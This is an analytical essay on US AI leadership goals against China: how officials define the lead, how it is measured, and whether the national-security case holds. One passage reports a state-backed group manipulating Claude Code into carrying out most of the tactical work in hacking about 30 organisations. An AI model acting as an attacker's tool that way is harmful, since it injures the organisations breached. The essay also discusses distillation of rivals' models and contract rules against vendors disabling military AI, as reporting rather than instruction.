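# American leadership in AI chips and models as a national-security goal: what it means, how it is measured and whether it is slipping

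## The goal as US officials have stated it, and the technology it concerns

Joe Biden's administration and Donald Trump's second administration have both treated American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a national-security goal, with China as the main rival. The goal covers AI chips, which are processors that do the arithmetic behind AI (Nvidia's are the best known), and AI models, which are the trained programs that run on those chips and power services such as ChatGPT. Some officials have called for a lead of a fixed size and others for the largest possible lead, and since 2025 the official word has been "dominance".

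### From two generations ahead to dominance

The oldest version of the goal was about chips only. Each new generation of chipmaking technology packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area of silicon. In April 2002 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that the US export agencies had a stated practice of keeping China two generations behind the state of the art in chip production. GAO also found that the agencies approved most sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and that American companies were unsure of the reasoning behind the decisions. By 2008, according to GAO, Chinese chipmakers were only one generation behind.

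In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, advised that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microelectronics and warned that the country was losing its edge.

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped the goal of leading by a set number of generations. His speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), dealt in part with export controls, which require a government licence to send a good or technology abroad. Sullivan described the older approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Under that approach, China could buy somewhat better chips whenever American ones improved. For technologies as basic as advanced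 logic chips, which compute, and memory chips, which store data, Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

The new goal, a lead as large as possible, has no point at which it is met, while officials could at least try to check whether China was two generations behind. It also gives the government a reason to slow a rival down, where before it might have been content with advancing faster itself. Sullivan cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that such measures could harm an adversary, and new export rules on AI chips for China followed three weeks later. His phrase about the size of the lead referred to chips, however. The speech mentioned AI only as one of several computing technologies, which it listed alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and ChatGPT did not come out for another two and a half months.

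Two years later the goal had spread to models. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as NSM-25. Its first objective was to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". To keep that lead, Biden said, the country had to go on developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), Brainard called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security in the coming years.

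Presenting the memorandum at the National Defense University, Sullivan warned that the lead was "not guaranteed" and that having the best models would help little if rivals were quicker to put theirs to military use. Sullivan also said that private companies were developing the technology with little government involvement, which is awkward for any government with such a goal, and that the state had paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics and the internet.

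Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It defined "artificial intelligence" but not "dominance". It also called for an action plan, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out that July. In its introduction, three of Trump's advisers said the country was in a race for global dominance, which they compared to the space race. A quotation from Trump before the table of contents calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. He was speaking of technology in general, with AI as the first example, though people often apply the words to AI alone. NSM-25 remained in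 effect until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Much of the thinking stayed the same despite the new vocabulary. Both administrations believed that the United States was ahead and could lose its lead. They attributed the lead to chips and data centres, and wanted more of them at home. They also wanted to keep the best chips from China while persuading other countries to adopt American AI. In 2024 Sullivan called this "protect and promote". The Action Plan combines stricter export enforcement with an offer to sell American AI to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance".

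The role of safety and regulation changed most. Under NSM-25, American success was to depend partly on leadership in global AI norms, and Sullivan argued that safety standards would speed up adoption, much as they had once allowed railways to run faster trains. Trump's advisers see most such rules as a handicap. The executive order revoked earlier policies as barriers to innovation, and the Action Plan criticises "burdensome regulations" in the proposals of international bodies. The two administrations also disagreed about energy. Biden's officials wanted the new data centres to use clean power, and Trump's dismissed such conditions as climate dogma.

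Biden's AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that tested new models with their developers' consent, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Action Plan, CAISI tests the most capable American models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its job also includes assessing what Chinese models can do, how far they repeat Communist Party positions and how widely they have been adopted.

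### China's declared aim

China has had its own public target since July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to *Full Translation*, the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), the plan called for China to be in step with the advanced level worldwide by 2020 and to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030, its AI theories, technologies and applications should reach "world-leading levels", and China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

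In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council said the country ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI but lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms. The plan also describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a matter of national security, so American officials are not alone in seeing a contest.

It is easy to read too much into the plan, which predates the large language models that now dominate the field and gives a lot of space to ideas such as swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing. Most of it reads as an industrial programme for catching up and then leading. A country can reach a world-leading level without shutting others out, although the ambition of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" could also be read as a wish to do so.

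### How an AI system comes about

An AI system starts with the design of a chip. Unlike a laptop's main processor, an AI chip, also called an accelerator, performs many thousands of multiplications and additions at the same time, and these operations make up nearly all of an AI model's work. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most developers use. AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, is the leading designer in China. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software from a handful of mostly American suppliers to produce a set of files containing the layout of many billions of transistors.

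Nvidia sends the layout to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC uses light to print the pattern onto silicon discs in layers, and the finest layers require machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside it, because an AI chip can often calculate faster than data can reach it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to Chinese customers.

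ASML's machines are the standard example of a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms or countries can perform that they can deny it to others. The United States does not control all the chokepoints in chipmaking. In 2025 the White House wrote of near-monopolies that America holds together with its close allies, which is a more modest claim than an American lead. Bob Work, a co-chair of the national commission on AI, had made the same point more bluntly in March 2021, in remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced. He said the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware but 110 miles, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, from being perhaps two generations behind. If China absorbed Taiwan, it would also take over the island's chip factories.

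A single chip is of little use for a large model, so developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a data centre, a building full of computers with its own cooling and a very large electricity supply. The prominent companies in this field are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei in China. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI, roughly the number of chips times the performance of each. Companies also rent it out over the internet, so a developer in one country can train a model on chips in another. A shortage of electricity can limit compute even where chips are plentiful. In the 2024 speech, Sullivan spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power to the American grid within a few years. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

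Training turns compute into a model. A language model is, mathematically, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text and has it calculate a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with what actually comes next, works out which small change to each weight would have made the right answer more probable, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

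A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each piece of text:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of text

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a good AI chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40 per cent of that because it has to wait for data, one chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand chips working together perfectly would need a little over two weeks. Policy on AI therefore quickly becomes policy on chips, because a developer with a tenth of the chips can still train the same model but needs ten times as long or a more efficient method.

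Training produces a file of model weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. NSM-25 therefore listed model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that the government should help to protect from foreign theft.

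An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese companies publish theirs. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, open or not, are called frontier models. In NSM-25, the White House defined them as systems near the cutting edge on widely accepted public tests, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

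A company without access to the weights of a rival's model can still learn a lot from it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The company asks the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to get versions that are smaller and cheaper to run. Others who can put questions to a model can distill it too, with or without permission.

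The last step is using the models, which people do through chatbots or through other companies' software that sends requests to a model in a data centre. Every answer takes computation, usually estimated at about two operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), and a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people. Compute therefore limits both how good a country's models are and how many customers its companies can serve.

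Officials use the term "AI stack" for the chips, the data centres that house them, the models, and the applications on top. The White House's lists vary a little. The Action Plan adds technical standards, and NSPM-11 adds data pipelines and the security measures around models. The Trump administration wants companies to export the layers together. Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department collects proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages, so that a country that buys American chips will also run American models and build its applications on them.

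## What it can mean to lead

A promise to keep the United States ahead does not specify what to count (chips, compute, the ability of the best model, or users) or how to compare the American figure with the Chinese one. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about how to compare them. Officials and their critics use at least six comparisons, sometimes several in one speech. Below, U is the American amount of whatever is being counted, and C is the Chinese amount.

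### Six readings of the goal

Being first means reaching a named milestone before China, by any margin. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended an extreme version of this goal in June 2026. He argued that even six days would matter with a model that finds security holes, because Americans could use that time to close the holes before China could do the same with its own model and break in (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

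That milestone is more concrete than the one people name most often, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental work a human can. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that anyone would know when a model had reached it. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he also asks what the winner could do with a six-month head start that would leave it in a categorically different position. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Neither objection quite answers Mast, whose argument requires only six days in which the lead can be used.

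A fixed margin is easier to check. It sets a minimum for the difference (U − C), the ratio (U ÷ C) or the lead in months, and the goal fails when the figure drops below that minimum. The old practice of keeping China two generations behind in chipmaking was a margin of this kind. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China's total compute be held to 10 per cent of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys from abroad (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). U ÷ C would then have to be at least 10, and a sound estimate of 12 per cent would show that the policy had failed. Moolenaar did not explain why he chose 10 per cent, or what China could do with 12 per cent that it could not do with 8.

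If the goal is to lead by as much as possible, no pair of values for U and C can show that the United States has failed. A critic would have to show that another feasible policy would have produced a larger lead, and nobody can observe what that policy would have done. Moolenaar's letter contains a similar goal that is easier to test, an "ever-widening gap" in compute. The United States misses that goal in any year when the gap shrinks.

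In 2022, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since called for the same for democracies in AI generally, because, he argues, they can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who share this view how large a lead would be enough, and getting no clear answer. A few conversations are weak evidence, but the problem is real, because without a number nobody can say when the lead is large enough to slow down.

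The goal can also be a share of the world total, which makes China only one of the competitors. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring this by counting the tokens that models process. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) pointed out that this is very hard to do, especially for Chinese systems.

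David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, gave 80 per cent as the threshold for victory, but on three different measures. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes him on 80 per cent of the world using the American stack. In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, the figure is American technology's share of global compute, and in the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, it is American companies' market share. A French firm that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips would count towards the compute target but against a target for models. Even "most users" is ambiguous. Microsoft's figures for November 2025, reported in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, show that a larger share of the population used AI in America than in China,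 but that China had more users.

Controlling chokepoints means being able to withhold something that China cannot replace in the time that matters. This does not depend on the sizes of U and C, because China could own more chips than the United States and still depend on machines that others can refuse to service. The United States has missed this goal if China produces a substitute in quantity, or if the ally that owns the chokepoint will not cooperate. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to the House committee, mentions a prototype in Shenzhen of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, with commercial use probably years away. The prototype does not yet break the chokepoint, because China is not producing the machines in quantity.

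The United States can also fall short of leadership by depending on a rival for supplies it needs. In October 2025 China announced export rules that, according to Froman, covered any product containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy rare earths. When each side can cut off something the other needs, both have a reason for restraint, and it is hard to call either the leader.

Having enough for defence means being able to protect a stated list of things, such as the power grid and military networks, no matter what AI China has. Richard Nixon's administration took this position on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency* describes choosing sufficiency over superiority as defensive and as a way to avoid wasteful arms races. The Soviet Union had 1,440 intercontinental missiles at the time and the United States had 1,054, but Nixon said in a report quoted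 in Time's *Nixon's World* that small numerical advantages had little military relevance.

With AI, the failure would show when AI as good as China's got through the defenses in a realistic exercise or a real attack. This could happen even to a country that was ahead on every test. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told Congress's US-China commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that AI already finds more software flaws than maintainers can fix, and that operators cannot easily restart some systems to install the repairs. Attackers can study a repair to work out the flaw behind it, then target anyone who has not installed it, so an American lead in finding flaws could help the other side attack.

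The nuclear precedent applies only partly to AI. Either superpower could devastate the other, so a few hundred extra missiles changed little. AI may not have a similar saturation point, and if what counts as enough rises with C, a policy of sufficiency could turn back into a race.

### Two policies and one starting point

The different meanings of leadership can support opposite policies. In an example with invented numbers, the United States has 100 units of AI strength and China has 60. Policy A is to build fast and sell freely, which helps both countries. Policy B is to restrict sales, which holds China back but also somewhat slows American companies' growth.

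| | Today | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (U) | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| China (C) | 60 | 120 | 65 |
| Difference (U − C) | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Ratio (U ÷ C) | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

Policy A makes the United States stronger by 50 units, compared with 20 under Policy B, but Policy B gives it the bigger lead, whether the lead is measured as a difference or a ratio. An official told to "keep the lead" could pick either policy, since the United States stays ahead under both.

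A is better for being first to a milestone at 140 units, because nobody reaches it under B. B is better for having at least one and a half times China's strength. For defence, the choice depends on whether the requirement rises with China's strength. If protecting the country takes 130 units regardless of China, only A is enough. If it takes one and a half times whatever China has, the United States needs 180 units under A and falls 30 short, while under B it needs 97.5 and has more than that.

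Share also counts countries other than the United States and China. Suppose the rest of the world has 40 units. The American share is then 50 per cent today, and it falls to 48 per cent under A and rises to 53 per cent under B. But restrictions might also push other countries to build their own systems. If the rest of the world grew to 90 units under B, the American share would drop to 44 per cent, even though the lead over China had widened. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, comes close to arguing for A on such grounds. It argues that success depends on American breakthroughs and on adoption abroad, and that slowing China at the margins is the wrong test.

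The difference and the ratio agree in the table, but they often diverge when both countries' figures grow quickly. If the United States went from 100 to 200 and China from 60 to 130, the difference would widen from 40 to 70 while the ratio fell from 1.67 to 1.54. An official could then truthfully report either that the gap was growing or that China was catching up.

Economists who study conflict have faced the same problem. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that models of contests usually made each side's success depend on the ratio of the resources committed, but that success could depend on the difference instead. If only the difference matters, having 100 units of resources against 60 is as good as having 1,040 against 1,000. In the simplest ratio model, the American chance of winning is U ÷ (U + C), or 63 per cent today, 56 per cent under policy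 A and 65 per cent under policy B.

For some uses of AI, the ratio is the natural comparison. If two countries search the same software for flaws at random, each at a speed proportional to its compute, the chance that the Americans find a given flaw first is U ÷ (U + C). A battle between drone swarms or a competition for customers may follow some other rule, so the right comparison may well differ by use.

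### Whose chip, whose data centre, whose model

Comparing U with C requires deciding what belongs in each. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan adds to American compute once it is running in Virginia, and it clearly belongs to the "American technology" that Sacks wanted the world to use. For chokepoints, the chip is both a strength and a weakness. Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell it to China, but a blockade of Taiwan would stop more chips from reaching Virginia. Cohen, in *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, traces the dependence further back, to the German and Japanese parts inside ASML's machines.

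Moolenaar has applied a stricter rule to China. *Moolenaar* (2025), a December press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports the congressman told Lutnick that Huawei's flagship chip had apparently come from Taiwan and South Korea, and that China was therefore weaker than it looked. By that rule, most of Nvidia's best chips would not count for the United States either. One fair reason to treat the two differently is that Nvidia can order more chips from TSMC, while US rules stop Huawei from doing so. On that reasoning, the test is whether a country can count on further supply, and the factory's location is only one indication of that.

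A data centre in the Gulf owned by an American company raises a similar problem. Lutnick's stated aim, which Moolenaar endorsed, was to keep more than half of the world's AI compute inside the United States, and every chip installed in Abu Dhabi makes that harder. The same chip counts as a gain under Sacks's measure, share of global compute, and would even if an Emirati company owned the building. If the goal is control, it matters who could shut the data centre down. Washington has power over the owner, but the host government controls the land and the electricity.

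The location and ownership of chips also don't show who is using them. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI of remotely using Nvidia chips in Thailand, which the Chinese government has denied. If true, chips that counted towards America's share of world compute were helping a Chinese company close the gap in models. For measuring a lead in models, it makes most sense to count compute by who uses it.

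Whether to include allies depends heavily on what leadership is taken to mean. Without them, the United States would control few chokepoints, since the best-known one is Dutch. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an Atlantic Council paper, describes Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that treats coordination with allies on chips and minerals as part of being competitive in AI. Amodei includes allies by speaking of democracies.

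But America can draw on an ally's strength only while the ally cooperates, and the ally may have worries of its own. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House official R. David Edelman recalls that the main topic at the Munich Security Conference was European anxiety about depending on American AI companies, because Washington might order them to cut Europe off. It seems reasonable to count an ally towards a chokepoint only where it has agreed to deny China the goods, and to leave allies out altogether if the goal is for America to be able to manage alone.

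Unreleased models are the hardest to count when judging who leads. A model that a company finishes but keeps in the laboratory counts toward being first, but it adds nothing to America's share of users. It helps with defence only if defenders can use it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic was giving Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws, to selected defenders without selling it to the public. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. A secret lead like this can surprise a rival but can hardly deter one. Comparisons of released models can also overstate or understate the American lead, because companies in both countries can hold models back.

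### One race or several

The six readings rest on the assumption that both countries want the same thing, which Lohn doubts. Lohn argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable system, whatever it takes, in the hope of AGI that could replace much of the workforce and improve itself, while China is trying to spread free models widely that are good enough for many jobs. Lohn warns against assuming that Beijing shares the American fixation with the cutting edge. Lohn's evidence is that China blocks American AI services and, according to Lutnick, had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale.

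Chan divides the Chinese effort further into making models efficient, getting people to adopt them, building AI into machines such as cars and robots, and becoming self-sufficient in chips. Chan told the House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. That comparison leaves out areas such as robotics, where Froman reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories.

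Lohn's colleagues at Georgetown's CSET accept that China is faster at spreading AI through its society but maintain that it has never played down its state-backed pursuit of AGI. China's newest five-year plan, from March 2026, calls for exploring paths to AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) lists Chinese companies and state-backed scientists who say they are aiming for AGI, though many expect it to come from robots learning in the physical world. Qian also notes that the plan's executive summary omits AGI, and calls Beijing curious about AGI rather than committed to it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says more bluntly in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China "very much sees it as a race".

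The thesis that the two countries are running different races therefore seems more convincing about what Chinese companies do than about what Beijing wants. Chan attributes the companies' focus on efficiency largely to a shortage of chips and money, and a company that cannot build the biggest model has good reason to praise small ones. With more chips, the same companies might well join the American race. The thesis is also only partly right about the United States. It fits the laboratories, but Krishnan and Sacks, who measure success by market share, are describing a race for reach.

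If the two countries want different things, both can be ahead at once, and comparing their leads requires judging what each kind is good for. Having the most capable model matters most where a small edge decides the outcome, as in Mast's six days. Reach matters most where other countries come to depend on the supplier. An American company can cut off a customer of its closed models overnight, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Free Chinese models therefore give China less leverage than the same number of paying customers would, although, as Lohn says, they do reduce American leverage.

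That could change if more foreign customers used Chinese models through Chinese cloud companies, which Chan says are expanding abroad, or if Beijing stopped giving its best models away. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites reports from mid-2026 that China was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. A government that cared only about reach would have little reason to restrict those exports.

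## The national-security argument, premise by premise

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI seldom set out their whole reasoning in one place. Pieced together from testimony, intelligence reports and policy papers, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI adds greatly to a country's military, intelligence, cyber and economic power.
2. What matters for security is a country's strength relative to its rival's.
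3. Being ahead in chips and models turns into that strength.
4. A lead of only months can matter, because AI speeds up AI research or because a single capability could be decisive.
5. Government policy can preserve the lead at an acceptable cost.

Someone who accepts the first two premises can still reject the conclusion. If the third is false, the money should go into using AI widely, regardless of who has the best AI. If the fifth is false, the goal may be sound but unachievable. The fourth is necessary only because the lead in models is short, with estimates from 2026 ranging from about three months to a year.

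Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the fullest statement of the case by an AI company in his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers, and Chhabra asked for limits on their access to chips and American models. The company has also given up some business for this position, refusing since September 2025 to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

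### What AI adds to national power

US intelligence agencies endorsed the first premise in their March 2026 annual threat assessment. They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief reports that they also concluded AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars. They added that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

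Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* describes the interview). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four.

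Sankar sells the system, and quick planning is useful only if the targets are right. CBS also asked him about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Bloomberg says killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg reported that military staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error was likely.

Chhabra's main evidence was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People made the strategic decisions but left 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to Claude, which found weaknesses, broke in and catalogued the stolen passwords. At the campaign's peak, Claude made several requests a second.

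All of these examples involve desk work and computer networks. The case is weaker on the battlefield, because most military AI needs a connection that an enemy will try to cut. The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into a weapon or a sensor. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to make AI work where communications fail, but it is at an early stage. A defender of the premise can answer that planning and intelligence are a large part of what a modern force does, and that Ukraine already uses AI in autonomous drones. The premise seems right today for intelligence and cyber operations, and it seems a reasonable forecast for other military uses.

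### Whether only the comparison counts

The second premise is almost obviously true in war, because a defence has to stop the attacks that the enemy can actually make. Chhabra defended it more broadly. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants China to need nothing from abroad and the rest of the world to depend on China, and that it has no interest in coexistence or a division of labour with the United States. If he is right, American gains from trade in AI with China would be temporary, and the trade would strengthen a rival.

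As evidence of China's intentions, Chhabra cited an April 2025 Politburo session where Xi Jinping told the party to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. Like China's 2017 plan, Xi's words are as consistent with wanting to catch up as with wanting to dominate. A cautious planner may not care which goal China has, since its capabilities would look the same for years either way.

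The premise fits some dangers badly, though. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The United States is safer from terrorists if China guards its models well. The premise also fits the spying campaign badly. The attackers used an American model, so America's lead did not protect the victims. Chhabra proposes to prevent this by keeping frontier models from companies headquartered in China. That would make the lead more of an advantage over China in particular, provided that spies cannot get around the ban as they have got around others.

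### Ding's theory of diffusion

The best-known challenge to the third premise is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding asks how earlier industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. The usual explanation, based on leading sectors, is that a country invents something, dominates the new industry while it is young, earns outsized profits and overtakes its rivals. By that account, the country with the best laboratories would have the advantage in AI.

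Ding thinks the story picks out the wrong technologies and the wrong moment. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, matter most. They keep improving, find uses in nearly every industry and need other inventions before they bring benefits. They take decades to affect growth, and their effect comes through many industries at once. The country that spreads the technology most thoroughly through its economy gains the most, even if the technology was invented elsewhere.

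In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it was better at adopting computers throughout its economy.

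He argues that the supply of ordinary engineers made the difference. A few brilliant inventors can produce a breakthrough, but a mechanised economy needs many thousands of competent people to adapt it to particular mills and offices, and schools and professional bodies to train them to common standards. A government that followed this advice would worry less about when China releases its next model and more about how many American hospitals, factories and army units have someone who can apply a model to their work.

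Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than its research record suggests, so he should not be read as predicting a Chinese victory. The American record is also mixed. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by The Cipher Brief, ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption in 2026, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore.

One objection to Ding's theory is that three industrial revolutions are a small sample. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies, because a new model reaches every customer over the internet on the day of its release, while factories had to rebuild to use electric motors. AI may even do some of the adaptation work that would otherwise require engineers. And some military uses don't depend on adoption across the economy. An intelligence agency can benefit from a single model that finds software flaws whether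 or not businesses use AI. Ding's theory therefore weakens the economic half of the third premise more than the cyber half.

Chhabra granted much of the point. He told the senators that America could "sprint ahead" in frontier models and still lose the marathon if companies and agencies adopted them too slowly. He also said that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice as large as America's. That matters if AI multiplies what a country already has. If American factories produce 100 units and Chinese ones 200, and AI raises output by half in both countries, the totals become 150 and 300, and China's margin grows from 100 to 150. For America to draw level, AI would have to multiply its output by twice as much as China's, for example by tripling it while China's rose by half. Chhabra takes this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that a small lead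 in models would do much to decide the competition.

### Months in the laboratory, years in the field

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for the military, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told the outlet that militaries need this time to get clean data, build secure systems to run the models on, set clear rules about who may decide what, and link the models to old equipment that was not designed for AI.

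The conclusion goes further than the evidence, however. What counts in the field is the laboratory lead adjusted for how long each side takes to adopt:

lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + Chinese delay − American delay

Slow military adoption cancels an American laboratory lead only if the American armed forces adopt models more slowly than China's by at least the length of the lead. With a seven-month lead, the American forces would still be seven months ahead in the field if both sides took 36 months to adopt a model. If China's forces took only 24 months, the American forces would be five months behind.

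There is no good public evidence of how quickly the Chinese armed forces absorb AI, so nobody can say whether they are slower than the American forces or put numbers into the formula. The Cipher Brief writes that China can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while Washington has to pass a law first. China does have legal powers over its companies, but even when they are ordered to cooperate, its armed forces still have to clean data and train officers. Even without numbers, the formula shows why the American delay deserves as much attention as the laboratory lead.

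### What NSPM-11 orders

NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is largely meant to shorten that delay. Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary, and it applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role. The White House gave them 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and close the gap between what is available to the public and what is available to their own staff. Other officials had 90 days to plan for secure computing facilities and a test range for AI.

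A second group of orders protects the models. The defence and energy secretaries and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against theft and "malicious distillation attacks". The government can share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, and help companies vet employees and secure data centres. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links this to a White House accusation in April that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale.

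The third group limits what vendors can do. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

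Trump's memorandum names no company, but Jack Shanahan, the general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "no other interpretation" than that it came out of a dispute with Anthropic (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, saw a wider problem of dependence on single suppliers. She warned that the policy would have little effect until officials had written it into each contract.

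In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the US government as a large customer of a technology it cannot replicate or easily give up. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use but leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do.

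### How the Pentagon gave up Claude

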